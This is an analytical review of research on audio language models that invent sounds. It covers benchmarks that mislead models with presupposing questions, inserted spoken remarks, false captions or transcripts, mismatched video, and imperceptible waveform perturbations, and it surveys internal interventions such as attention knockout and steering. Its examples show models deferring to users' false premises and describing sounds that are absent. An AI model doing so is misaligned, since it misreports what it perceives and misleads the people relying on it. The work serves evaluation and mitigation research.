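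### Questions that take the sound for granted

*Audio Hallucination Attacks*, published in March 2026, has about 6,500 questions on everyday recordings and music. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to generate, from each clip's human captions, two absent sounds that would suit the scene and two random ones. They wrote a direct question about each sound ("Is a dog barking present in the audio?") and a question that presupposes it, such as how many times a cow moos. They used GPT-5.2 to label whether each response treated the sound as present. Its labels matched human judgements on 92.4 per cent of a sample of 200.

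The table shows how often each model accepted an absent sound. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| | Direct question, random sound | Direct question, plausible sound | Presupposing question, random sound | Presupposing question, plausible sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.68% | 80.14% | 79.97% | 77.63% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.58% | 28.32% | 68.74% | 79.19% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.63% | 21.35% | 76.25% | 85.99% |
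| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.90% | 15.63% | 87.05% | 89.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.88% | 22.02% | 59.67% | 71.07% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.35% | 64.34% | 84.37% | 90.67% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **38.6%** | **76.0%** | **82.3%** |

Gemini 3 Pro accepted 10.88 per cent of random sounds as present when asked directly and 59.67 per cent when the question presupposed them. For a clip of ocean waves, it correctly denied that seagulls were audible, but described them when asked how far away they were. Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose from 1.90 to 87.05 per cent. It usually answers "no" when asked whether a sound is present, so its low rate on direct questions may reflect that bias more than accurate detection.

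The form of the question affected acceptance much more than the plausibility of the sound. On average, presupposing the sound raised acceptance by 50 points for random sounds and 44 for plausible ones. Plausibility raised it by 13 points for direct questions and 6 for questions that presupposed the sound, though Qwen3-Omni accepted slightly fewer plausible sounds than random ones when asked directly. The models' prior about which sounds are likely therefore has some effect, but it can't explain why they accept beeping in a nature recording, which looks more like deference to the user.

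A less social explanation is that a model may have learned to accept the premise of such questions, because people rarely ask when a siren starts in a recording that has no siren. Asking "When does the siren start, if there is one?" would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps the form of the question but doesn't imply that there is a siren.

Some of the "absent" sounds may also be present. The researchers checked that the captions for a clip agreed with one another, but captions can agree and still omit sounds. Examples on the project page of *Audio Hallucination Attacks* include a dancehall track that supposedly has no drum machine and a hip-hop track with a snare, a kick drum and a crash cymbal but supposedly no hi-hat. A model that reports either instrument could well be right. As in POPE, such labelling errors probably affect plausible sounds most, so the true effect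 of plausibility may be even smaller.

The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier position contributes to the next word. Qwen2.5-Omni's average attention to the audio was lower for presupposing questions than for direct ones. They conclude that a presupposition makes the model focus less on the sound. The measurement fits this explanation, but attention could also differ simply because a question about how far away the seagulls are calls for a longer and different answer than a yes-or-no question does. Asking the same presupposing questions about sounds that are present would remove this difference in the type of answer.

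### Spoken remarks in the recording

The second attack in *Audio Hallucination Attacks* puts the false claim into the audio. The researchers used Gemini to write a remark such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance", converted it to speech with a synthesiser, and placed it before the original clip. They then asked the model being tested either to describe everything it heard or to answer a question that assumed the sound was present.

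| | Remark, then description, random sound | Remark, then description, plausible sound | Remark, then presupposing question, random sound | Remark, then presupposing question, plausible sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 10.52% | 10.47% | 96.49% | 93.22% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 68.87% | 94.57% | 59.59% | 96.71% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.69% | 47.87% | 91.71% | 95.72% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.50% | 58.24% | 98.66% | 99.19% |
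| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.19% | 38.82% | 67.01% | 79.65% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 74.43% | 96.32% | 64.74% | 95.93% |
| **Average** | **46.5%** | **57.7%** | **79.7%** | **93.4%** |

(For Audio Flamingo 3, the text of the paper gives 53.40 and 67.05 per cent where its table has 58.50 and 58.24, and the 95.35 per cent in its summary appears nowhere in the table.)

The researchers conclude that false claims in the audio are much more effective than false claims in the question. As evidence, they cite Qwen2.5-Omni's rate for plausible sounds on what they call explicit questions, which rose from 28.32 to 94.57 per cent. However, an explicit question is a yes-or-no question when the false claim is in the question and a request for a description when it is in the audio, so the spoken remark is not the only difference. The request made a large difference for R1-AQA, which said "yes" to most absent sounds when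 asked directly but mentioned only about a tenth of them when describing a clip, even though a voice had just named them.

Presupposing questions allow a fairer comparison because their form is the same with and without the remark. The remark raised average acceptance by about 4 points for random sounds and 11 for plausible ones. For Gemini 3 Pro it added 7 to 9 points, while the presupposition alone had added 49. The spoken remark seems to influence the models somewhat, but the user's question has a larger effect.

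In four of the 24 comparisons, the model accepted fewer sounds with presupposing questions than with the other form, although the researchers describe the increase in hallucination as consistent. One of the four was R1-AQA on plausible sounds without a remark. The other three included a remark: Qwen2.5-Omni on random sounds, and GPT 4 Audio on both random and plausible sounds. The researchers may also have classified the questions inconsistently, since the project page of *Audio Hallucination Attacks* labels the same request for a description "explicit" for one clip and "implicit" for another.

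### Whether believing a speaker is an error of perception

If someone in a recording says "I can hear a dog", the remark is evidence of a dog, because the speaner was there and may have heard a faint bark that the microphone missed. A model can sensibly infer from the remark that there is probably a dog, even if an experimenter added the speech afterwards. It makes a perceptual error when it claims to hear the bark itself. A grounded answer would report the remark and add that no bark is audible.

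Several published responses describe sounds that were not in the audio. Gemini 3 Pro quoted a speaker's mention of a piano, then described two piano phrases and gave a time for each. Qwen3-Omni reported the "cha-ching" of a cash register in a clip of a motorboat. Audio Flamingo 3 called a nonexistent cat's meowing "high-pitched and repetitive".

Other responses are harder to classify because they are hallucinations but very likely depend on the audio. Asked to time absent sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 placed a siren at 1.2 to 2.2 seconds, a flushing toilet at 1.7 to 2.7 seconds and birdsong at 1.1 to 1.9 seconds. Each clip opens with the spoken remark, so these times probably match when the speaker names the sound. The model may have located the word "siren" and reported its timing as that of an actual siren.

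The published rates count all these responses alike. They would be more informative if the researchers had separated responses that attribute the sound to the speaker from those that describe it as heard. An unrelated remark before the clip would also have been a useful control.

### False descriptions

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much models trust written text, using the MCR-BENCH benchmark. It has 3,000 items covering general questions about recordings, non-verbal vocal sounds, and emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*. Seven models answered each question under four conditions: with no description of the clip, a true one, an unrelated one or a false one. GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions from the question and its answer, so "Are people speaking?" became "There are people speaking" and "There are no people speaking".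 The prompt included a warning that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven models, calculated from the published results.

| | No description | True description | Unrelated description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 72.7% | 96.6% | 67.9% | 6.8% |
| Vocal sounds | 52.6% | 90.2% | 46.7% | 10.4% |
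| Emotion | 37.7% | 96.6% | 35.5% | 2.3% |

Unrelated descriptions lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, so the much larger drop with false descriptions comes from their content. False descriptions cut the accuracy of even the most resistant model on general questions, Audio Flamingo 2, from 68.0 to 35.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues measured confidence in two models and found it at least as high with false descriptions as with true ones.

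In the emotion task, it is somewhat reasonable for a model that is right 38 per cent of the time on its own to prefer a description that, according to the prompt, somebody derived from the audio. This is harder to justify for the general questions, of which Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5 per cent correctly without a description and 1.5 per cent with a false one. The description contains the answer and the model repeats it, so the errors come from reliance on another source rather than from a prior about sounds.

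### False transcripts

The prompt in MCR-BENCH left the models to decide how much to rely on the text. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, told them to follow the audio. The resulting benchmark, ALME, has 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item pairs a recorded sentence with a transcript in which one element is wrong, such as a number, a negation or a time of day. The prompt says that the transcript may be incorrect and that the model should answer from what it hears. A question with two options then asks about the altered element. Text dominance is measured as

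text dominance ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

For comparison, Billa gave two of the models a Whisper transcript instead of the recording, so they had to choose between two written versions under the same warnings.

| | Wrong answers with audio alone | Follows false transcript over audio | Follows false transcript over Whisper's transcript |
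|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 17.8% | 48.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1% | 63.2% | not tested |

Billa concludes that the models can understand the speech but can't weigh it against text as well as they weigh one text against another, and that poor hearing is not the main reason. This is convincing for Gemini but less so for the others. A model that can't make out a word might guess between the two options when it has no transcript and copy the transcript when it has one. Half of its guesses would be right, so the share of words it missed would be twice its error rate with audio alone. That share is 5.6 per cent for Gemini, which leaves 11 of the 16.6 points unexplained. Missed words could account for as much as 14.6 of the 23.2 points for GPT-4o and 44.2 of the 63.2 for Qwen2-Audio.

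These estimates are rough and probably too high, since some errors have nothing to do with hearing. Qwen2-Audio was wrong on 22.8 per cent of the questions even when given a correct transcript and no audio. But the comparison between two texts isn't conclusive, because it includes only items where Whisper had transcribed the key element correctly, and no such filter was applied to what the audio models could hear.

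Changing the warning in the prompt greatly affected how often Gemini followed the false transcript. On the English and Japanese items, the rate was 19.0 per cent with the standard warning, 7.9 per cent with an instruction to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8 per cent with a statement that somebody had deliberately corrupted it. This is consistent with the model weighting a source by its stated reliability.

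The warning's effect is weaker evidence that the model listened more closely. Every question had two options and the transcript supported one of them, so a model that followed the warning could choose the other without listening to the recording. Attaching the same warning to a correct transcript would reveal this strategy. An instruction to transcribe the speech first and answer from that transcription raised the rate to 33.0 per cent, perhaps because the model copied the transcript already in the prompt.

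The order of the inputs matters too. In ALME the transcript comes after the recording. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the task with synthetic speech and tried both orders. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 70 to 71 per cent of cases when the text came last, but only 47 to 50 per cent when it came first. Much of its apparent preference for text therefore depended on the text coming last. Ultravox followed the text in 56 to 66 per cent of cases in either order.

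### Words against tone of voice

Within a recording, a speaker's words can also conflict with their tone of voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on emotional speech with a benchmark called LISTEN, which has 7,939 items by Billa's count. In some clips the words and the voice expressed the same emotion, in others they conflicted, and in others the words were neutral or absent.

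The models answered "neutral" when the words were neutral or absent. They improved little when words and voice agreed, and failed to identify the emotion when the two conflicted. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely largely on the words rather than on how they are spoken.

If a model reports happiness when a speaker says "wonderful" in a bitter voice, it has given too much weight to one part of the audio, the words. Its answer still comes from the recording, so this failure differs from following a false transcript, deferring to the user, or giving the answer it would have given without the sound.

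### True text with a silent recording

A model given a correct transcript along with the recording will usually answer correctly, but this doesn't show which of the two it used. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Listen, Do Not Copy* by pairing the same text with real audio and with silence. They tested Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Ming-flash-omni 2.0, which all accept text, images, audio and video.

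Adding a transcript that contained the answer raised average accuracy from about 53 to 94 per cent. All three models scored 100 per cent when silence replaced the recording, so the text alone was evidently enough. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the sound when they had it.

A further test with wrong text comes closer to proving that. On the main transcription task, Qwen3-Omni copied the wrong answer 94.2 per cent of the time and MiniCPM-o 99.8 per cent. Ming's rate was lower, at 47.0 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to its failure to follow the answer format rather than to better listening.

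Zhang and colleagues then tried clues that direct the model to part of the recording without giving the answer, such as the seconds during which a speaker is active. With silent audio, the models' combined score on transcription and counting speakers fell to zero, which they take as evidence that the clues can't replace the sound. That is plausible for transcription, but a model that guessed "two" when counting speakers would sometimes be right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the models declined to answer or gave unusable replies. If so, the result doesn't show how much they could have inferred from the clue.

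In the silent test, a model hallucinates if the user asks what the speaker said and it repeats the supplied transcript. The words match the original recording, but they are a false claim about the silent one. Repeating the transcript would be correct if the user had asked what the transcript contains.

### Pictures that suggest a sound

In a video, the picture can supply the false cue. AVHBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, tests audio-visual models for hallucinations across video and audio. CMM, also from 2025, covers language, images and audio. Zhang and colleagues cite it, among other works, as evidence that visual or language priors can override the audio.

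*When Vision Speaks for Sound*, published in May 2026, alters the soundtrack of videos but not the picture. The researchers used videos of accidents such as falls and breakages, where the picture strongly suggests a particular sound. They muted some soundtracks, replaced others with sound from a different video, and shifted others by about two seconds. The table shows the share of correct answers on the original and altered videos.

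| | Sound present (original) | Silence recognised (muted) | Match accepted (original) | Mismatch recognised (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
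| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

The researchers also measured *false silence*, the share of original videos that a model labels silent. They report that it was near zero, so the models invent sounds much more often than they miss a real soundtrack. But a low rate doesn't show that a model detects sound well, because a model that never reports silence would score zero. Qwen3-Omni recognised none of the muted soundtracks as silent. Ming recognised more than half of them and still did well on the originals, so it can to some extent tell silence from sound.

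The researchers state that every model hallucinated on more than 63 per cent of both the muted and the swapped videos. This can't be right for Ming, which answered 54.9 per cent of the muted videos correctly.

When a model describes a thud as a skateboarder hits the concrete in a muted video, it is most likely drawing on the sounds that usually accompany such a picture, since the video contains no statement about sound for it to accept. This is the same sort of expectation as the language prior, but the picture prompts it instead of words.

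The size of the effect is less certain, because the question for muted videos was "Describe the audio you hear in this video", which presupposes that there is some. In a small demonstration by Niu and colleagues, several models described speech in clips that were labelled as silent and had no picture. Pairing the silent soundtrack with a blank screen would show how much the picture adds. The automatic judge was also instructed to treat an ambiguous response to a muted video as a claim that sound and picture were synchronized, which could cause some evasive answers to be counted as hallucinations.

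The figures for swapped soundtracks are weaker evidence of hallucination. The researchers prompted the model to describe what it saw and heard, not to judge whether the two belonged together. A model could describe both accurately without mentioning the mismatch, and the judge would probably count this as an error, since it treated unclear responses as accepting the match. However, one of the researchers' examples of an undesirable answer is a clear hallucination. The picture shows an optics demonstration and the voice explains how to use a centrifuge, but the answer describes the narrator as explaining the optics.

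Another default is to assume that sound and images are synchronised. Qwen3-Omni called every original video synchronised and recognised only 1.4 per cent of those with shifted soundtracks. The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 about a video with its sound delayed by 2.39 seconds, through an interface that passed on only the images. It replied that the impact sound lined up with the fall. Because the model had received no sound, this is closer to what Asadi and colleagues call a mirage than to a misjudged delay.

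### Changes to the waveform that people may not notice

A listener can notice a spoken remark or a false caption and decide how much to believe it. An attacker can also make small, calculated changes to the waveform. Wang and colleagues cite speech recognition studies from 2018 and 2019 showing that such changes can steer a recogniser towards a transcript the attacker chose, and that people may be unable to hear them.

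An attack of this sort wouldn't reveal a language prior, deference or trust, because the altered audio itself produces the answer and the model has no separate claim to accept or reject. If the model reported a dog that nobody could hear, that would still be an audio hallucination by a listener's standard.

The 2018 and 2019 studies concern systems that only transcribe, so they don't establish how easily the same approach would make an audio language model report an absent sound in a free-form answer. A fair test would need people to confirm that the edited clip sounds the same as the original, and a random change of equal size as a control.

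## What the model's internals show about its use of audio

When a model overlooks a sound, its answer alone doesn't show where the sound was lost. The encoder may never have captured it, the language model may not have taken in what the encoder captured, or the language model may have taken it in but given more weight to something else, such as a false transcript. Better encoders would help only in the first case. Researchers who have the model's weights can look inside it for evidence of which one occurred.

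Attention is the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. In each layer, every position assigns weights to itself and the positions before it. The weights add up to 1, and the position takes in information from each of these positions in proportion to its weight.

An attention head is one such set of weights. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel and often gather different kinds of information. Qwen2-Audio has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all.

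Activation patching tests whether a part of the model's computation affects the answer. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, such as a doorbell clip and a dog clip, and copies some of the internal numbers from the doorbell run into the dog run. If the answer moves from "a dog" towards "a doorbell", those numbers carry information that the answer depends on.

### Total attention and attention per token

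Researchers often explain text dominance by saying that the model attends too little to the audio. Whether it does depends on how they count. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compare the average attention that one text token and one audio token receive:

dominance index = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to audio / number of audio tokens)

Suppose the ten-second doorbell clip takes up 250 tokens and the question takes up 25, and the audio receives 60 per cent of the attention and the question 40 per cent. Each audio token then receives an average of 60 / 250, or 0.24 per cent, and each text token 40 / 25, or 1.6 per cent, which is almost seven times as much. Both sets of figures are correct, and a paper could use the totals to argue that the model favours audio or the per-token averages to argue that it favours text.

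Wu and colleagues found a real case of this in a video model, VideoLLaMA3-7B. Its dominance index in the last two layers was 157.53, which suggests an overwhelming preference for text, but the video tokens together received 50.9 per cent of the attention to the input.

They then ran Qwen2-Audio on emotional speech and repeated the audio tokens, which added no information. With ten copies, the index in the last two layers rose from 1.16 to 8.70. They conclude that redundant tokens dilute attention. But if the copies had only divided the original tokens' attention among themselves, the index would have risen tenfold, to 11.6. The smaller rise implies that the audio overall gained a little attention relative to the text, even though the index made the model look much more text-dominant.

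In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) measured attention to find out which audio tokens a model can discard to save computation. At the second layer of Qwen3-Omni-30B, the text positions sent 16.2 per cent of their attention to audio, compared with 3.6 per cent to images and 3.9 per cent to video. The audio, images and video came from different tests, so the researchers also gave two models the same 40 exam passages in three forms.

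| | Tokens (median) | Total attention | Attention per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Omni-30B* | | | |
| Read aloud | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% |
| Picture of the page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% |
| Plain text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% |
| *Qwen2.5-Omni-3B* | | | |
| Read aloud | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% |
| Picture of the page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% |
| Plain text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% |

The models gave speech more than twice as much attention as a picture of the same words. They gave plain text the most, both in total and per token. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, text received only slightly more total attention than speech, but over seven times as much per token. The models answered about as many questions correctly from the recording as from the text (29 and 30 out of 40 for the smaller model), so they evidently had access to the spoken words despite the low attention per token.

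Neither count measures how far an answer depends on the recording. Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, asked models which of four sounds in a clip started first, ended last or went on longest. When Audio Flamingo 3 answered questions about the first sound, text drew more attention than audio in most layers. Its accuracy on those questions was nevertheless 60.4 per cent with the recording and 25.6 per cent with silence, where guessing would give 25. Nearly everything it got right beyond chance came from the input to which it paid less attention. (Qwen2-Audio had identical scores with the recording and with silence on all three kinds of question, so the audio may never have reached it in that test.)

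Wu and colleagues report something similar for images. They sorted questions by the dominance index of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image model. In the group where text dominated most, removing the image cut accuracy from 30 to 10 per cent. They interpret this as a sign that the model attends least to the images it most needs. The result is at least as good a reason to doubt that the index measures need or use, and Wu and colleagues warn that the index is not a causal measure of a modality's importance.

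### Removing the influence of the text

Interventions give better evidence because researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its answer. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, published in June 2026, Cho and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a spoken sentence and a written version that contradicted it. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to look for the attention heads and other components that mattered most for answering from text alone, and did the same for audio alone. They call each set a circuit, although the sets were large. Each had to reproduce at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance, which took 20 per cent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 per cent in Ultravox.

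They then disabled the text circuit at the positions of the written sentence by replacing its activity with average values. The share of answers that followed the audio rose from 33–44 per cent to 67–85 per cent in Qwen2-Audio, depending on the type of contradiction, and from 18–37 to 81–95 per cent in Ultravox. This shows that the spoken words were still present in a usable form when the models' answers followed the text.

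Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio, but their experiment doesn't establish this. If text and audio support different answers and the text has a stronger effect, removing the text will make the model give the audio's answer even if there was no suppression. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to measure how strongly the audio supports its answer with and without the false text.

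The proposed remedy, back-patching, strengthens the audio. It runs the model once, saves the internal vectors for the audio tokens at a late layer, and copies them into an earlier layer in a second run. The layers after that one then process audio information that is already in a form close to text. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 30 to 46 per cent in Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 48 per cent in Ultravox. In English the gains were smaller, at 10 and 3 points respectively.

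Cho and colleagues treat an even split as the point of balance, but at that point a person who asked what the speaker said would still get the wrong answer half the time. A damaged model guessing between two options would also produce an even split, so a move towards 50 per cent is ambiguous. Some results do point to a real effect. For example, on German sentences with altered time words, Ultravox moved away from an even split, from 54 to 67 per cent.

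A second group, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), failed to reproduce the gain in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. They rebuilt the English task with a different speech synthesiser and used the published layer settings for Qwen2-Audio. Back-patching changed the outcome on 26 of 300 items, improving 14 and worsening 12. The gain was 0.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 4.0. They compare this with the original gain of 16 points, an average over eight languages. The original English gain of 10 points would be a fairer comparison, but it also lies well outside the interval. They attribute the difference to sensitivity to the exact settings and do not claim to have refuted the original result. Back-patching is still of little practical use so far, because the gain disappeared with a new synthetic voice.

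Their October 2026 study is mainly about conflict between text and voice, such as a written claim that the speaker is male alongside a woman's voice. A simple classifier recovered the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal numbers with 100 per cent accuracy from layer 13 of the encoder onwards, and the information still reached the language model. So the encoder didn't cause the model's errors about gender. They give no comparable figure for emotion, and a classifier shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

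Banerjee and colleagues tried to strengthen the audio by multiplying its vectors by five, but the model followed the text just as often, and its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 100 to 10 per cent. They therefore tried to weaken the text with attention knockout, which zeroes the attention from chosen positions to the false claim. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions.

| Positions cut off from the claim | Emotion: answers that match the voice | Emotion: accuracy when text and voice agree | Gender: answers that match the voice | Gender: accuracy when text and voice agree |
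|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 6.7% | 100% |
| The answer position only | 0% | 100% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Every position after the claim | 53.3% | 36.7% | 71.7% | 80.0% |

Blocking access to the claim only at the position that produces the answer made almost no difference, because the model had already copied the claim into its representations of the question and the options. Blocking access at every position after the claim let the voice influence the answer, but greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary items, especially for emotion.

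The results were better when the model described the speaker in its own words and the researchers applied the block only in the middle layers, 10 to 21. The share of descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 100 per cent to 37.5 per cent for emotion and 43.3 per cent for gender. About half of the descriptions named the true emotion or gender, up from none. Accuracy rose slightly on items where text and voice agreed. Without audio, the model still answered from the written claim as well as before, so the block had not simply deleted the claim. The samples were small, and the interval for emotion runs from 21 to 57 per cent.

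In Banerjee and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, voice-consistent answers rose from 0 to 53.3 per cent and from 6.7 to 71.7 per cent. These results contradict their statement that the effect appears only in free-form answers and that multiple-choice benchmarks may miss it. Which positions they cut off matters more than the answer format, though the format does affect how many copies of the claim there are and how much damage it takes to remove them.

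For this one model, the evidence suggests that audio information reaches the language model but the text outweighs it. That fits the earlier finding by Jo and colleagues that a classifier could recover musical information from a model's last layer when the model answered wrongly.

### Strengthening or redirecting attention to the audio

Banerjee and colleagues amplified every audio vector equally, but a more selective method worked better on ordinary questions. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (March 2026), Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya calculated, for each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 attention heads, the share of the last prompt token's attention that goes to the audio. They selected the 20 heads whose share correlated most closely with whether the model answered correctly, and called them audio specialists.

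The name is somewhat misleading, because they ranked heads by the size of the correlation and ignored its sign, so a head that attends to the audio more when the model is wrong could also qualify. Such heads count negatively when they combine the heads into a single "listening" score. The score was higher on questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer, as expected if the score tracks the use of audio.

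To steer the model, the researchers ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. In the layers that contained specialist heads, they took the difference in internal states between the two runs, scaled it up and added it to the state from which the model produces its answer. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MMAU questions.

| | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
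| No intervention | 49.2% | 64.5% |
| Steering with the best single layer | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| Steering with layers of the 20 specialist heads | 57.3% | 69.4% |

The same procedure with 20 random heads gained about 2 points on each model, compared with 8 and 5 for the specialist heads. The choice of layers therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

The method amplifies whatever difference the recording made, whether or not the model interpreted it correctly. If a model mistakes the doorbell for a telephone, steering should make it more confident in that mistake. Glazer and colleagues measured only multiple-choice accuracy, so the effect on invented sounds in open-ended answers is unknown.

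Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether a model needs more attention to audio or better-placed attention. One intervention raised the attention scores of all audio tokens. The other, called scaling, multiplied the scores by a constant. Depending on the constant, this concentrates attention on the audio tokens that already have the most or spreads it more evenly. They applied both interventions to Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 and counted how many wrong answers became right.

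At its best setting, scaling corrected 20.5 per cent of Audio Flamingo 3's errors, while raising all the scores corrected 15.8 per cent. For DeSTA2.5, the figures were 20.1 and 10.1 per cent. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that too little attention to audio can't fully explain these errors.

The conclusion is plausible, but counting only corrected errors is a poor way to establish it. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, so an intervention that caused this for 60 per cent of wrong answers would also correct 20 per cent of all wrong answers. Scaling in every layer reduced Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying which sound came first from 59.8 to 51.1 per cent. Given the number of errors it corrected, it must have made about a quarter of the correct answers wrong.

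Scaling in a single layer worked better, raising average accuracy over both models from 55.9 to 59.1 per cent. The best layer was the 20th in Audio Flamingo 3 and the 9th in DeSTA2.5. Kulkarni and colleagues don't mention choosing these layers on separate questions, so part of this small gain may come from picking the best of many attempts. Audio Flamingo 3 improved with more concentrated attention, while DeSTA2.5 improved with more even attention.

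### Attention to the wrong sound

While the studies described so far concern sounds that a model fails to use, *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun et al., November 2026) examines sounds that a model invents. The researchers asked Audio Flamingo 3 to describe 495 clips and compared its attention while it wrote about real events and about hallucinated ones. The total attention to audio was similar in both cases, so the model hadn't simply stopped attending to the recording when it hallucinated, but it often attended to different moments.

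To find out what those moments contained, they used a technique called LatentLens. It compares the model's internal vector for a stretch of audio with a large store of vectors made by running written captions through the same language model. The captions with the most similar vectors serve as a rough translation of the audio vector. In a test on clips with known sounds, at least one of the five nearest captions named the right sound for 64.4 per cent of Audio Flamingo 3's audio vectors. When silence replaced the clips, this fell to 3.0 per cent.

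They applied this to the clip where silencing the audio behind an invented goat had also removed the real water from the description. The captions nearest to the audio behind "water" described water, but the captions nearest to the audio behind "goat" described something else.

Their detector applies the same idea to every sound in a description:

1. For each sound, find the three audio positions with the most attention in each of a group of middle layers.
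2. Retrieve the captions nearest to each position.
3. Count one vote for each position whose captions mention the sound or a broader or narrower term for it.
4. Flag the sound as hallucinated if it has too few votes.

Audio Flamingo 3 has eight layers in the group, so a sound can get at most 24 votes. On one collection, a sound needed five votes to pass.

The remedy, differential masking, protects the ten most attended positions of every sound that passed. For each flagged sound, it silences the ten most attended unprotected positions, and the model then describes the edited clip. STAG also uses a model's internal scores to decide what to delete, but it doesn't protect other sounds this way. The table gives results on AudioSet Strong, a collection in which people marked the sounds in each clip. The rates of wrongly flagged real sounds are calculated from the published figures.

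| | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Step-Audio 2 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detector* | | | |
| Hallucinated sounds flagged | 65.7% | 62.3% | 72.9% |
| Real sounds wrongly flagged | 6.5% | 18.8% | 29.9% |
| *Hallucinated share of the sounds described* | | | |
| Original description | 22.7% | 30.5% | 19.7% |
| Random masking | 26.7% | 38.7% | 35.2% |
| Masking without protection | 16.8% | 23.4% | 19.4% |
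| Differential masking | 14.9% | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| *Share of labelled sounds described* | | | |
| Original description | 31.8% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Masking without protection | 33.5% | 36.7% | 27.8% |
| Differential masking | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.8% |

Random masking made hallucination worse in all three models, so the benefit depends on which part of the audio is silenced. This is the study's best evidence that the attended audio contributes to the hallucination. Without this result, one could argue that the model invents the goat for other reasons and would attend to some part of the input anyway.

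The loss of the water was not typical. Even without protection, masking slightly increased the share of labelled sounds that Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni described. Protection lowered the hallucinated share by a further 2 points in those models but did not help Step-Audio 2 mini. That model gained almost nothing from the whole procedure and described fewer real sounds afterwards.

The detection figures are probably too favourable. Sun and colleagues describe the test clips in the main text as a sample from the data left over after tuning, but they state in an appendix that, according to the records, the clips were selected after the outcomes had been inspected. They therefore say that their precision and recall curves are not an additional independent test.

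About a third of Audio Flamingo 3's hallucinated sounds also passed the detector, which means the model had attended to audio that seemed to match them. Some of these may be mishearings, where the model's internal representation of the recording is wrong. Others may be real sounds that the annotators missed. The detector uses only that internal representation, so it can't identify errors that the encoder makes.

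### From small open models to closed systems

The interventions described here all require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as Google and OpenAI do not provide for their commercial systems. The researchers mostly worked on open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Park and colleagues examined a 30-billion-parameter model, but studied only its attention and the effect of discarding tokens.

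Qwen2-Audio appears in most of these studies, but it may not represent open models well. Park and colleagues measured how much the vectors for audio tokens change over the first two layers of 13 models. The vectors changed by 14 per cent of their original length in Qwen2-Audio, the least of any model, and by between 40 and 210 per cent in the 11 models outside the Qwen-Audio series. Park and colleagues' method for predicting attention worked on those 11 models but failed on the two Qwen-Audio models.

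Cho and colleagues also found that the text and audio circuits of Qwen2-Audio hardly overlapped at the positions that hold the spoken or written sentence, while those of Ultravox shared many components. Since the location of a fault and the best treatment differ between two open models of similar size, there is little reason to assume that either carries over to Gemini.

Behavioural tests can answer part of the question for closed systems. Billa's results suggest that when Gemini 2.0 Flash followed a false transcript, it could usually make out the spoken words. Researchers would need access to the model's weights to test whether it didn't use the audio once it had a transcript, or used it but relied more on the transcript. Google's researchers could repeat the attention knockout on Gemini, with the same questions and a matched set where the transcript is true.

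## Experiments that try to reduce hallucination

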